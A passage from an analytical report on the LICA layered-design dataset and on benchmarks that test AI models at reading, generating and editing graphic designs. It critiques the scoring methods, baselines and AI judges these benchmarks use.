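The model trained on artificial designs scored 27.23 decibels, against 26.22 for the one trained on PrismLayersPro, which means about a fifth less squared error. A model trained on artificial designs also did better on 147 real designs from outside both collections, scoring 29.35 against 28.74. For these designs, the researchers could check only the picture that the layers formed together. Not every measure improved. For example, the model trained on the 18,000 artificial designs was slightly less precise at finding the area of each layer.

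Adding more artificial data soon stopped helping. With 500,000 designs, the score for individual layers was 26.75, lower than with 18,000. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat their training runs, so chance may explain some of the small differences.

There is still a case for a dataset of 1.5 million designs. The artificial designs all start from the same 18,000, so making more of them adds many mixtures but relatively little new material. Random placement can teach a model to separate a headline from a photo, but not where the headline should go. To learn that, the model needs designs that somebody arranged on purpose, and LICA has far more of those than Crello or PrismLayersPro.

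Wu and colleagues cite LICA as related work but didn't train or test on it. Their table of layered datasets lists only Crello, PrismLayersPro and their own. They describe the existing collections as having around 20,000 designs each, though Lica had announced 1.5 million two months earlier. A likely reason for leaving LICA out is that its public sample has only 1,148 layouts, which would add little to a training set of 18,000.

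The sample is large enough for testing, though. Zhu and colleagues used it to test a model that finds each component in a flat image, including parts hidden behind something else. They redrew all 1,148 pictures from Lica's records, so the format evidently works outside the startup. Their main score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses components, invents them or draws loose boxes around them. Their model scored 71.0 on the LICA sample, against 45.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 39.4 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was weaker at layer order and correctly found and ordered only 47% of overlapping pairs.

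The same paper ended LICA's lead in size after six months. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom work for the online design company Canva, trained their model on 10.4 million designs, about 5.4 million of which were designers' own works with their original layers. The team released 100,000 designs, 87 times as many as Lica did. Size alone is therefore a weak advantage for Gamma, because a competitor with years of files from its users or designers can assemble a larger collection.

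Researchers have also used the sample to test whether models can arrange a design. In *PLAYGROUND* (October 2026), Lee, Heo and colleagues presented a system that places supplied text and images in stages, checking the picture after each stage. They trained it on Crello and tested it on Crello and LICA. GPT-5 rated the results from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including layout, legibility and colour.

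| Average of the six ratings | Crello | LICA |
|---|---|---|
| System's designs | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Original designs | 4.24 | 4.56 |

The system did as well on designs from LICA, a collection it had never seen, as on those from Crello. The originals in LICA were rated higher than those in Crello on all six criteria, so the gap between the system and the originals was more than twice as wide on LICA. The higher ratings are some evidence that Lica's sample is of high quality, but they came from an AI judge, and Lica may have picked good examples to publish. Lee and colleagues also had AI write titles for the LICA designs, which may have made the originals seem to match their purpose unusually well.

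Only Lica has reported training a model on a large part of the dataset. Deganutti and colleagues needed to track each component from frame to frame to check whether AI-generated videos matched their instructions, so they fine-tuned an existing detection model on about 500,000 LICA layouts. In correct videos rendered by Lica's engine, the fine-tuned model reliably tracked 728 of 894 animated components, compared with 266 for the original model. This comparison somewhat overstates the dataset's value, because the original model had been trained on aerial photographs, and a few thousand designs might have produced much of the same gain.

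## How well AI models read a design, April 2026

*Graphic-Design-Bench* has 49 tasks in five areas. Models answer questions about an existing design in the understanding tasks and produce a new or altered one in the generation tasks.

| Area | Understanding tasks | Generation tasks | Example of an understanding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 8 | 4 | Find every component and name its type |
| Typography | 10 | 2 | Name the font of a headline |
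| Vector graphics | 5 | 5 | Say what a piece of SVG code depicts |
| Templates and meaning | 5 | 2 | Decide whether two layouts share a template |
| Animation | 5 | 3 | Put shuffled frames in order |

Lica's public sample includes a record of every component, so the researchers could show a model the finished picture, ask for the headline's font, for example, and check the answer against the file. Most understanding tasks use the same 989 still layouts, and questions about single components cover up to three from each layout. The vector tasks use 300 graphics, and the animation tasks use 100 animated designs. The understanding column includes five vector tasks, but three of them involve repairing or changing code.

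The understanding tests covered four general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Separate image and video models handled many of the generation tasks. Newer models have since replaced these four. *FontBench*, a font-recognition test from September 2026, includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The researchers called a task "mostly solved" if the best model scored above 95%, "partially solved" between 80% and 95%, and "unsolved" below 80%. They also called a task "partially solved" when models managed the easy cases but not the hard ones. They chose these high thresholds with design experts because even an error of a few pixels usually needs correcting by hand. The thresholds are not adjusted for how easy an answer is to guess.

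### Finding the components

To test whether a model knows where a component is, the researchers compare its predicted box with the correct one. The standard measure is intersection over union:

overlap = area that the boxes share ÷ area that they cover together

Suppose a button is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and a model draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far right. The box and the button share 150 × 100 = 15,000 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000, so the overlap is 15,000 / 25,000 = 0.6. Tests commonly accept anything above 0.5, so this box passes, although a button placed there would look wrong.

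The cut-off also gives odd results for long, thin components. The museum's headline is 1200 pixels wide and 96 high, so a box 399 pixels too far right would pass, but one 33 pixels too low would fail.

Average precision extends the measure to a whole list of boxes. The tester sorts the boxes by the model's confidence and works down the list. A box is correct if it passes the cut-off, has the right type and matches a component that no earlier box has matched. At each step, precision is the share of boxes checked so far that are correct, and recall is the share of components found.

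Suppose a slide has four text boxes and a model lists three, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second. Each correct box raises recall by a quarter, so the average precision is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2/3, or about 0.42. The two boxes the model missed add nothing. The tester calculates this for each component type across all the layouts, then takes the mean.

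GPT-5.4 scored 6.4% on the 989 layouts, which had about 15 components each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.0% and Flash-Lite 0.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 3.6% on a stricter version of the measure, which averages the scores at ten cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95.

The 6.4% score makes detection look worse than it is, because Lica's prompt asked for boxes and types but not for confidence, which left no meaningful way to rank the boxes. If their order is arbitrary, precision stays roughly constant down the list, and average precision is roughly precision times recall. A model would therefore score about 6% if a quarter of its boxes were correct and it found a quarter of the components. Even that accuracy is far too low for software that has to move the right photo.

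Layer order is harder to judge. The researchers gave each model a list of a layout's components, typically about 12, and asked for their order from back to front. They scored the answers with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of components:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

If a model swaps the museum's headline and logo, two of the three pairs are still right, and tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. But the slide would look the same, because the headline and logo don't overlap, so tau penalises some mistakes that are invisible in the picture. Other mistakes ruin the design. In one example, GPT-5.4's order hid text behind the background.

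Flash-Lite had the best tau, 0.567, but *Graphic-Design-Bench* defines tau in two ways. The main text describes it as the share of pairs in the right order, which would mean Flash-Lite ordered 57% of pairs correctly, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The appendix gives the formula above, which would mean it ordered 78% correctly. The 78% figure is somewhat more likely because the paper's results for ordering animation frames fit the appendix formula.

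### What a constant answer would score

The researchers report how often some of the correct answers occur. Readers can use these shares to calculate the score of a program that ignores the picture and always gives the same answer.

| Question | Sample | Best model | Constant answer | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this image rotated? | Nearly 2,600 images | GPT-5.4, 80.0% | No | 84.4% |
| Does this image have a special crop? | Nearly 2,600 images | Claude Opus 4.6, 76.9% | No | 91.8% |
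| Is this image in a decorative frame? | 1,863 images | Claude Opus 4.6, 84.6% | No | 85.0% |
| What type is this component? | 2,943 components | GPT-5.4, 46.1% | Text | 41.5% |
| What shape is the canvas? | 989 layouts | GPT-5.4, 93.9% | 16:9 | 34.8% |
| Is this text curved? | 2,556 texts | GPT-5.4, 99.5% | No | 99.0% |

Giving the same answer every time scores higher than every model on rotation and cropping, and roughly ties with Claude on frames, where they differ by about seven images. Lica's researchers nevertheless list image rotation as partially solved because the best model just reached 80%.

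The models differ much more clearly in recognising canvas shape. GPT-5.4 got it right nearly every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.5%, Flash-Lite 23.6% and Claude 9.3%. The latter three would have scored higher by always answering 16:9.

The average squared error in counting components shows a similar split. Layouts average 15.7 components, with a standard deviation of 14.0, so a program that always answered 16 would have an average squared error of about 14² = 196. GPT-5.4 (134) and Claude (151) did better, but Gemini 3.1 Pro (343) and Flash-Lite (376) did much worse.

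For rare features, the share found is more informative than overall accuracy, because a model that always answers "no" can score well without finding any. Claude found 52% of the framed photos, and about half of the images it reported as framed were. It also found 24 of the 26 curved texts, and GPT-5.4 found 23. Both Gemini models found none, yet their accuracy was 97% or more because only 1% of the texts were curved.

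Some of the questions may be impossible to answer from the picture alone. If a designer rotates an upright drawing of a leaf by 40 degrees, the file records a rotation, but the result may look just like a leaf drawn at that angle. A logo also looks the same whether the file stores it as a vector graphic or an image. People could also do badly on these tasks, and the researchers had not yet published human scores for comparison.

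Outsiders can't easily repeat all of these tests, because *GDB*, Lica's published software for the benchmark, runs only 45 of the 49 tasks. It leaves out layer order and the three image tasks at the top of the table, where the constant answer did best.

### Fonts, colours and text styles

The typography tasks use about 2,560 pieces of text in 167 font families. GPT-5.4 usually did best, but it named the correct font less than a quarter of the time.

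| Property | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font family | 23.7% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Colour close enough | 63.3% | 38.2% | 11.4% |
| Font weight | 55.2% | 49.1% | 40.7% |
| Alignment | 85.1% | 86.1% | 44.1% |
| Average error in font size | 9.0 pixels | 10.8 pixels | 35.5 pixels |

GPT-5.4's correct answers were mostly common fonts such as Poppins, Montserrat and Roboto. Some wrong answers were closer than others. When shown the word "Message" in Lora, a serif font, GPT-5.4 answered Cormorant Garamond, which is also a serif, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered Bebas Neue, a tall sans-serif display font.

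The researchers scored colour answers by how different they looked to a person from the correct colour, and accepted differences below 5. GPT-5.4's average difference was 5.6, just outside that limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 55, which means its answers were typically unrelated to the correct colour.

About half of the texts had the regular weight of 400, so always answering 400 would have scored about as well on weight as Claude did.

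In the style-range task, models had to find every stretch of text with its own style, such as the yellow word in the museum's headline. Claude's answers overlapped the correct stretches by 98% on average. But 2,549 of the 2,568 texts had one style throughout, so marking the entire text would have been correct for nearly all of them. On the 19 texts with several styles, the best average overlap was 82%. No model got the range, font, weight, size and colour all exactly right for any text.

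*A Typography Benchmark for Co-Creative Graphic-Design Agents* later reported a font score of 29.9% on the same texts, with exact recovery of styles still at zero. Newer models do much better when the text stands alone. In *FontBench*, which uses plain specimens in 49 font families, Claude Opus 5.5 identified 65.1% of the fonts and GPT-6 Astra 45.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 12.5%, more than twice its score on Lica's designs, so the crowded layouts and larger choice of fonts in those designs probably explain part of the difficulty.

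### Weak perception or a faulty test?

A model could score low because it can't perceive a design, misunderstood the question, received a shrunken picture, or gave a correct answer that the software couldn't read. The cause can only be inferred, because Lica used one fixed prompt for most tasks and left a systematic study of prompts for later.

Some scores are too low for poor perception to explain well. Claude got 7.2% on component types, where random guessing among the four options would get 25%. The most likely explanation is that the software rejected many of its answers, perhaps because they contained more than the single word requested.

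The prompt could also cause errors because it identifies a component by its position and size in pixels but doesn't give the size of the canvas. If an AI service halved the width and height of the museum's slide before passing it to the model, the headline would move from left 120, top 900 to left 60, top 450, and the coordinates in the prompt would point to the wrong place. This could lower a score towards the level of guessing, but not as far below it as Claude's.

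There is more direct evidence of trouble with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. It gave empty responses to several questions about colour. On a task asking for one sentence on a design's purpose, its long reasoning ended up in the answer and pulled its score down to 54, while the other models scored 88 to 90. The researchers left that result out of their table but kept the model's colour scores.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar but simpler colour test in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, using a single piece of text on a plain background and four colours to choose from. Gemini 3 Pro was right 94% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash every time. These models are slightly older and the test was much easier, but the next version is unlikely to have become unable to distinguish basic colours.

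The box scores may have a similar problem. Lica asked for the left position, top position, width and height in pixels, but Google Cloud's instructions for Gemini describe a format that gives the top, left, bottom and right edges on a scale from 0 to 1000. In that format, the museum's headline is [833, 63, 922, 688]. Lica's software would treat these numbers as a box that starts 833 pixels from the left and 63 from the top, and is 922 wide and 688 high. That box would end 751 pixels from the top, above the real headline, which starts at 900, so a perfect answer in Gemini's format would score zero.

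Whether Gemini answered this way is unknown, but other tests suggest that it can locate components. When Lica tested how well the models locate a single text block, the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes was 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.81 for Claude and 0.86 for GPT-5.4. Finding one known text is easier than finding 15 components. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 39.4 in Zhu and colleagues' test on Lica's public sample, against 1.0% in Lica's own test. The two tests use different measures, but probably not different enough to explain such a gap.

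In Lica's own tests, changing the prompt raised Claude's accuracy at naming a design's category from 17% to 79% on the same pictures. The first prompt asked for the category in the model's own words, and the second included a list of categories. Without the list, the scoring marked "social media graphic" as wrong when the expected answer was "Instagram post".

Better prompts wouldn't fix everything, since GPT-5.4 gave usable answers to most questions and still failed to identify three-quarters of the fonts. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, 15 models chose between regular, bold, italic and bold italic, and the best was right 34% of the time, against 25% by chance. Larger models were not consistently better. The researchers then trained a small open model on 3,000 artificial examples, which greatly improved its recognition of font size but hardly helped with bold and italic.

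That result gives some support to Lica's approach. If models lack examples that link a picture to its font and size, a dataset with complete text records can supply them. Such a dataset may not help with features that a model's image-processing parts fail to capture.

### Vector code and templates

The models did much better reading code than examining pictures. For each of the 300 vector graphics, they received only the SVG code and a question with four possible answers. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 93.7% of the questions about meaning, such as what object the code depicts. Gemini did best on visual properties, such as the main colour or the number of shapes, answering 87.0% correctly.

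The code for a red circle contains both the colour and the word "circle", so a language model can answer simple questions without working out what the image looks like. Questions are harder when one shape covers another. Claude wrote the questions and is not included in the results.

Models also did well at recognising layouts from the same template, but a very simple program kept up with them. The program compares the lists of fonts in two layouts:

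similarity = number of fonts in both layouts ÷ number of different fonts in total

If the museum's title and closing slides both use Arimo and Lora, their similarity is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. A third layout uses Arimo and Poppins, so it shares one of the three fonts used between it and either slide, and its similarity to each is 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33.

| Task | Sample | Font lists | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
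| Decide whether two layouts share a template | 1,000 pairs | 97.7% | 96.7% | 62.6% |
| Rank 20 layouts by similarity to another | 200 rankings | 96.3% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Sort layouts into templates | 50 sets | 92.8% | 93.7% | 85.9% |

The ranking score gives full marks for putting a layout from the right template first, half marks for putting one second, and so on. The sorting score corrects for groups that match by chance.

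Comparing font lists works so well because designers tend to keep the fonts when they make another layout from a template, while they change the words, photos and sometimes the colours. Lica's dataset also has so many fonts that two unrelated templates rarely share the same combination. The program gets exact font names from the layered file, so it never has to recognise a font by its appearance. Comparing the pictures or the colours instead gave only 77% to 78% on the pairs.

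The AI models received the layered descriptions as well as the pictures. The researchers conclude that the models paid too little attention to the fonts. But for the pairs, the researchers asked only whether two layouts came from the same template, without explaining what that meant. GPT-5.4 answered "different" for 874 of the 1,000 pairs. It was right about every pair it called the same, but it found only a quarter of the matching pairs. The same model ranked similar layouts almost perfectly, so it could evidently recognise the similarity and was just too strict about what counted as a match. A clearer definition or a few examples might have corrected this.

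Font lists would be much less useful inside a company that uses one font for everything, and they can't help with a flat image.

### Animation

To test whether models understand the order of events, the researchers shuffled four frames from each of 100 animations and asked the models to restore the order. Four frames have 24 possible orders, so random guessing gets 4.2% exactly right. GPT-5.4 got 16%, Claude 15% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%. With only 100 animations, these differences are too small to rank the models.

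GPT-5.4 identified the first frame 80% of the time. That frame is often easy to spot because many components have not appeared yet. The other three frames have six possible orders, so a model that found the first frame that often and guessed the rest would get about 13% of sequences completely right (0.80 × 1/6). GPT-5.4 did little better than that. Many of Lica's animations are short entrances, so the later frames may sometimes be nearly identical, and no model could order those reliably.

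Timing accuracy also depends on how many components move. Claude's estimates of how long a movement took were off by an average of 0.12 seconds when a design had one animated component and 0.58 seconds when it had several. All the models misjudged the length of the whole video by more than six seconds on average.

Naming the type of movement was even harder, with overall scores from 3.0% to 10.7%. The lowest score, from Gemini choosing from a list of 32 names, was about what random guessing would give. GPT-5.4 and Claude received still frames taken at regular intervals, so a movement of less than a second could fall between two frames. Gemini did no better, although it received the full video.

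The overlapping movement names are part of the problem, because a model that answers "ascend" for "rise" has probably seen the movement correctly. Designs with several moving components were also harder because the models had to list the movements in order of appearance, even when components appeared together. But most models also scored zero on designs with only one moving component. Claude did best on those, with 13.3%, apparently two designs out of 15. The researchers suspect that movements such as "tumble" and "stomp" are rare in the videos used to train these models.

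## How well AI models make and edit a design, April 2026

Most of the 16 generation tasks in *Graphic-Design-Bench* require many requests to paid image and video services, so they use fewer examples than the understanding tasks. The benchmark used two image models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, for most of its work on flat images.

| Task | Sample | Measure | GPT-Image-1.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image |
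|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a design from a brief | 100 layouts | Text rendered correctly | 75.4% | 72.6% |
| Convert to a new shape | 13 layouts | All text kept | 100% | 92% |
| Convert to a new shape | 13 layouts | All core assets kept | 23% | 100% |
| Insert styled text | Not stated | Correct font | 19.0% | 46.8% |
| Remove text | 100 layouts | Text gone | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Remove text | 100 layouts | Match with the correct background (PSNR) | 16.6 decibels | 30.2 decibels |

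For the first task, the models received a purpose, a description of the layout and style, and a list of texts to include word for word. According to text-recognition software, about a quarter of the text in the results didn't match the request. Some of the errors may belong to the software, which can misread script or curved lettering. The researchers gave no score for the original designs, which would have shown how often that happens. The two models had almost identical scores for general attractiveness.

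In the conversion task, the models turned 13 tall designs into squares, and people checked the results. GPT-Image-1.5 kept all the text in every design but kept all the core assets, such as the main pictures and shapes, in only three. Gemini kept all the core assets in all 13 and got the text wrong in one. Although the sample is tiny, the gap between 3 and 13 is too wide to be due to chance. The museum's square post avoided this kind of loss because it started from a layered file.

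### Placing missing components

Another task tests whether language models can place a component correctly. The researchers removed one or more components from each of 989 layouts, gave the models the incomplete picture and the missing components, and asked for coordinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average overlap of 0.24 between its boxes and the originals when one component was missing, and 0.20 when several were. The museum's 180-pixel logo would have an overlap of 0.24 if it were the right size but 110 pixels too far to the left.

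A component can often go in more than one place, so a placement that differs from the original isn't necessarily wrong. When an AI judge compared the completed designs with the originals, it preferred Gemini's version 31% of the time when one component was missing and 33% when several were. Versions as good as the originals would win about half the time. With one component missing, GPT-5.4 won 29% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 won 26%, but both fell to 17% with several missing. In one example, the models put the related words "Jobs" and "About" too far apart or in the wrong order.

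In a similar task, the image models had to paint a missing picture back into a layout. Across 100 layouts, Gemini's insertions were much closer to the originals, but GPT-Image-1.5 scored higher with software that predicts human preferences.

### Editing text in a flat image

To test text insertion, the researchers erased a piece of text from a picture, marked the empty area, and gave the models the exact words, font, size, colour and position. The new text often spilled out of the marked area or changed things beside it. Gemini used the right font less than half the time, and its letter size was off by an average of 28 pixels. A separate small model identified the fonts, so its mistakes affect the font scores.

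Removing text was easier. Both models erased about 95% of it, but Gemini restored the background much better. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 13.6 decibels lower, which means its squared pixel error was about 23 times Gemini's. It often shifted the colours of the whole picture, including areas it was instructed to leave alone.

A company could prevent some of this damage by copying the protected pixels back from the original picture. In a layered design, deleting the text component removes the text without requiring this step.

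### Vector graphics, animations and videos

Language models can also draw by writing SVG code. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini reproduce 300 graphics, then rendered the code and measured each image's structural similarity to the original. This measure compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and identical images score 1.

With only a written description, all three models scored 0.72 to 0.73. When given the picture, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.918, Claude barely improved (0.744), and Gemini fell to 0.695. Only 84% of Gemini's files could be rendered, partly because its longer answers ended before the code was complete. GPT-5.4's gain probably comes as much from the extra information in the picture as from drawing skill. A description of a leaf icon may not mention which way the leaf points, so a model can lose points for drawing a good leaf that points the other way.

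In the tasks that involved changing existing code, the models repaired 900 damaged files. Gemini's repaired code shared 93% of its text with the correct version, compared with 79% for GPT-5.4. Neither model was very good at making files smaller without changing the picture. SVGO, a standard non-AI program, reduced 300 files to 63% of their original size, while GPT-5.4 reduced them to 87% and Gemini to 88%. Both models also misplaced shapes when an edit combined rotation with scaling.

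Animations were harder still. The models wrote 50 of them in Lottie, a format that stores an animation as code. GPT-5.4 had the highest similarity, 0.598, when it received a picture as well as a description. For an original that showed a pointing hand with moving blue sparks, GPT-5.4 drew a distorted hand that didn't move, and Claude drew a moving cursor.

The video tests had only ten examples each. In one, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo received a finished design and a list of movements for its numbered components. They often moved the whole picture or the wrong parts, because the input didn't identify which part was "component 4". In a simpler test with one named type of movement, Veo got six out of ten right and Sora three. In the third test, the models made short marketing videos from written briefs. People judged 79% of Sora's text and 69% of Veo's to be correct, and both models put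 about 80% of the components in the right place.

### Writing structure against painting pixels

Only two tasks directly compare the two ways of making a design. In style completion, a model sees finished layouts from a template and has to style another to match. Suppose the museum has finished its title and closing slides, but a third has only unstyled text and empty boxes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received the layered descriptions as well as pictures, and filled in the fonts, sizes and colours. The two image models received pictures and a wireframe, and had to paint the whole slide.

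In recolouring, the models had to apply a new set of colours to a design without changing anything else. The similarity scores below cover only results that could be rendered.

| Model | Output | Style completion: usable results | Similarity | Recolouring: usable results | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Structure | 132 of 140 | 0.796 | 193 of 200 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Structure | 77 of 140 | 0.810 | 127 of 200 | 0.652 |
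| GPT-Image-1.5 | Pixels | 140 of 140 | 0.617 | 200 of 200 | 0.519 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Pixels | 138 of 140 | 0.649 | 193 of 200 | 0.662 |

Structured output looks clearly better for style completion, but 45% of Gemini's structured files were unusable. If each failure counts as zero, GPT-5.4 leads with 0.75, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from first place to last with 0.45. A broken file is easier to detect than a misspelled word in a slide generated as an image, so a product can discard the file and ask the model again.

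The test also favoured the structured models, which received the exact words and positions and only had to leave them unchanged, while the image models had to redraw every letter. The structured models matched the fonts 96% to 97% of the time, but could mostly copy them from the finished layouts. They matched about 78% of the colours, which required more judgement.

The similarity score is nearly useless for measuring recolouring. It compares each result with the design in its old colours, so a model that changed nothing would score a perfect 1. Gemini's image model having the highest score therefore doesn't show that it was best at recolouring. The structured files allow a better check. In these, GPT-5.4 kept nearly all positions and sizes, and about 95% of its colours were close to the new palette, though it used only 78% of the palette's colours. The researchers had no equivalent check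 for the painted versions.

These results support using Lica's approach to edit an existing design, where the words and positions are already known and should stay the same. They are much weaker evidence about making a new design, because only image models made designs from a brief. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the output's form from the quality of the model, because different models produced the structured and painted versions.

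Later systems divide the work. *LayerCanvas* (2026), which makes infographics for AI learning assistants, keeps the shapes and text as SVG code. It leaves the text out of the image the model paints, then draws the words on top as editable vectors. *UniWorld-Design* describes an AI agent that generates layers, splits one of them further if necessary, edits it with other tools and reassembles the design.

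### Why design is hard to score

One style-completion example is a slide with a question about whether people who care for an elderly person should work from home. Both structured versions were coherent and suited the template, but used its colours in different places from the original. They scored 0.367 and 0.322. GPT-Image-1.5 generated an image with an inconsistent style and scored 0.529. Gemini's image model replaced the question with one about COVID-19 and still scored 0.456.

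For example, suppose a slide has a pale background (brightness 230) and dark text (30) covering a tenth of its area. If a model swaps the two colours, every pixel changes by 200, and the mean squared error is 200² = 40,000. If a model leaves out the text, only a tenth of the pixels change, and the error is 4,000. The blank slide has a tenth of the error of the swapped one, even though the swapped one is still readable.

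Hirsch and colleagues point out that rules based on geometry usually penalise components that overlap or don't line up, although magazine and poster designers often do both on purpose. A design can also follow all these rules and still fail because its colours clash or its least important words are the largest.

*Graphic-Design-Bench* has a similar problem with colour. Its harmony score is highest when the colours are evenly spaced around the colour wheel:

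harmony = 1 − (variance of the gaps between colours ÷ largest possible variance)

Pure red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart in hue, so they score a perfect 1. Three blues at 200, 210 and 220 degrees have gaps of 10, 10 and 340 degrees, so they score about 0.58, though many companies would still choose them. Both structured models scored 1.000 on the benchmark's measure of visual hierarchy in both tasks, so that measure didn't distinguish between them.

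AI judges can consider the whole design, but Hirsch and colleagues warn that the judges' scores are noisy, depend on the prompt's wording, and mix up attractiveness with correctness. For example, an AI judge preferred GPT-Image-1.5's version to the designer's own square version for eight of the 13 converted layouts. Only three of the model's designs had all their core assets, so at least five of the eight preferred designs were missing a core asset.

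In May 2026, Lica and Contra, a network for creative freelancers, published *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a study of what professional designers prefer. Ten designers compared pictures from four image models. Five judged how well the pictures matched descriptions of their content, and the other five focused on style. Each designer ranked all four pictures for 80 prompts on each criterion, such as typography or colour.

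The designers agreed more often than they would by chance, but only moderately. They agreed about as much as people ranking food or films, and less than people judging the quality of photo-like images. They agreed most on typography and the accuracy of positions, and least on colour harmony. So a lab could probably build a useful test of typography, but would have more trouble building one for colour.

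The researchers also tested nine automatic judges. None agreed with the majority of designers more than 55% of the time, while an individual designer did so about 74% of the time. One of the nine was PickScore, which *Graphic-Design-Bench* uses to compare image models, so that benchmark's finding that two models were about equally attractive doesn't mean much. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61%. The strongest commercial models, which the study didn't test as judges, might have done better.

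### The overall tally

The text of *Graphic-Design-Bench* classes two of the 49 tasks as mostly solved, 25 as partially solved and 22 as unsolved. One of its tables lists 23 unsolved tasks, which would make 50. That table's list of partially solved tasks includes "content swap", which doesn't appear in the results and may be left over from an earlier version. Without it, the table has two mostly solved, 24 partially solved and 23 unsolved tasks, which adds up to 49.

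Both of the mostly solved tasks involve recognising layouts from the same template. Of the 16 generation tasks, nine are partially solved and seven are unsolved. These labels are only a rough guide. Text insertion counts as partially solved, even though the best model chose the right font less than half the time. But the researchers understate the models' abilities when they write that 22 tasks show no meaningful progress beyond chance. GPT-5.4's font recognition, for example, was poor but far better than guessing.

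The small samples matter most for video. Veo succeeded in six tries out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%. Sora succeeded in three out of ten, which is compatible with 7% to 65%, so the test can't establish which is better. People judged the converted layouts and some of the videos, but software produced almost all the other scores. All the models were commercial ones from three companies. None was a specialised design model, which would have been the most interesting comparison for Lica.

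Lica also had a stake in the outcome, since the paper recommends training on layered designs, which Lica had to offer. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and others can check them because the prompts and much of the software are public. But the choice of tasks and thresholds affects how large the remaining problem looks.

### Newer models and other benchmarks

Lica designed its software to accept new models, including open ones, but the public page had no table of results in April 2026. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the generation tasks on models released since then.

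The nearest thing is *GDB-Reward* (Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues, September 2026), which shares two authors with the benchmark. It used some of the benchmark's measures to test two open image models on 100 layouts from Lica's data. The older model, FLUX.1-dev, got 45% of the text right, and FLUX.2-dev got 87%. FLUX.2-dev's score is higher than GPT-Image-1.5's 75%, but the two tests used different prompts and layouts. The FLUX prompts were supposed to include each piece of text and its position, which may have made the task easier.

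The researchers then used the same measures as a training signal. For each layout, a language model wrote 12 prompts, an image model generated a design from each, and software scored the results. Training changed only the language model, making it more likely to write prompts like those that had scored above the average for the 12. The overall score rose from 0.398 to 0.559 with FLUX.1-dev and from 0.560 to 0.647 with FLUX.2-dev. Text accuracy with FLUX.1-dev rose to 64%.

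These gains are partly circular, since the researchers trained and tested with the same measures. They also scored how well the finished designs still conveyed their original purpose, on a scale of 0 to 100. That score hardly changed with FLUX.1-dev (52.5 to 52.7) and fell with FLUX.2-dev (65.0 to 61.6). A model can therefore score much better on the benchmark without making designs that communicate better.

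*PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from outside Lica, gives a clearer view of progress in writing structure. It tests whether AI agents can turn 500 flow diagrams from scientific papers into PowerPoint slides with editable text, shapes and arrows. Each slide had to pass checks on the file, the meaning of the diagram and its legibility before it could earn any points for detail. An attractive slide with a reversed arrow would score zero, though it could still do well on a similarity score.

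GPT-5.5, which is newer than the GPT-5.4 in Lica's tests, scored 9.6 out of 100 at medium reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 at the same level and 77.3 at a higher one. Claude Opus 5's best score was 35.9. Most models still did badly, with a median score of 24.4 across 36 combinations of model, software and effort. Only 32% of all the slides passed every check. More reasoning effort helped only up to a point, as Astra's score dropped to 68.8 at maximum effort, which cost about five times as much.

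The agents nearly always produced a working file. Most failures came from wrong connections or labels. Among the slides that passed, problems with text accounted for 53% of the points lost, and the largest single fault was text that wrapped onto an extra line when rendered. Agents that inspected their rendered slides more often tended to score higher.

These results make Lica's April scores for structured output look dated, and they show that general-purpose models can improve very quickly at this work without a specialist design company. But a copied diagram is much easier to check than an original one, and the agents didn't have to decide what a good slide would look like.

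*DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested AI on work closer to a designer's job, using 35 briefs for things such as packaging, campaigns and product pictures. Some briefs had several versions, making 43 assignments in all, and many included rounds of feedback from an imaginary client. GPT-6 Astra completed all 43, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 35 and ran out of time on the other eight. Astra had an image generator and Claude didn't, so the test compared two complete systems more than the models themselves.

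On the main set of assignments, every finished job contained the right kinds of files. But when an AI judge checked 28 assignments that both systems finished, it reported at least one missed requirement in 11 of Astra's and five of Claude's. In one assignment, the client chose a direction for a range of five packages and asked for a different green. Astra changed the colour on a sample of two packages, while Claude delivered all five. The brief called for all five once the client had chosen, but the system's instructions said to make only the requested change, so it isn't obvious that Astra was wrong.

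The judge's verdicts also depended heavily on its rules. In a small follow-up with an earlier OpenAI model, Pan and Wang had the judge score the same work again under revised rules. Two text reports that had received 16 and 68 out of 100 both received 100. One piece of work got 59 with the two competing entries in one order and 89 with the order reversed. Professional designers had not yet reviewed any of the work, so nobody knows how much of it a client would have accepted.

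## August 2026, the acquisition and its reasons

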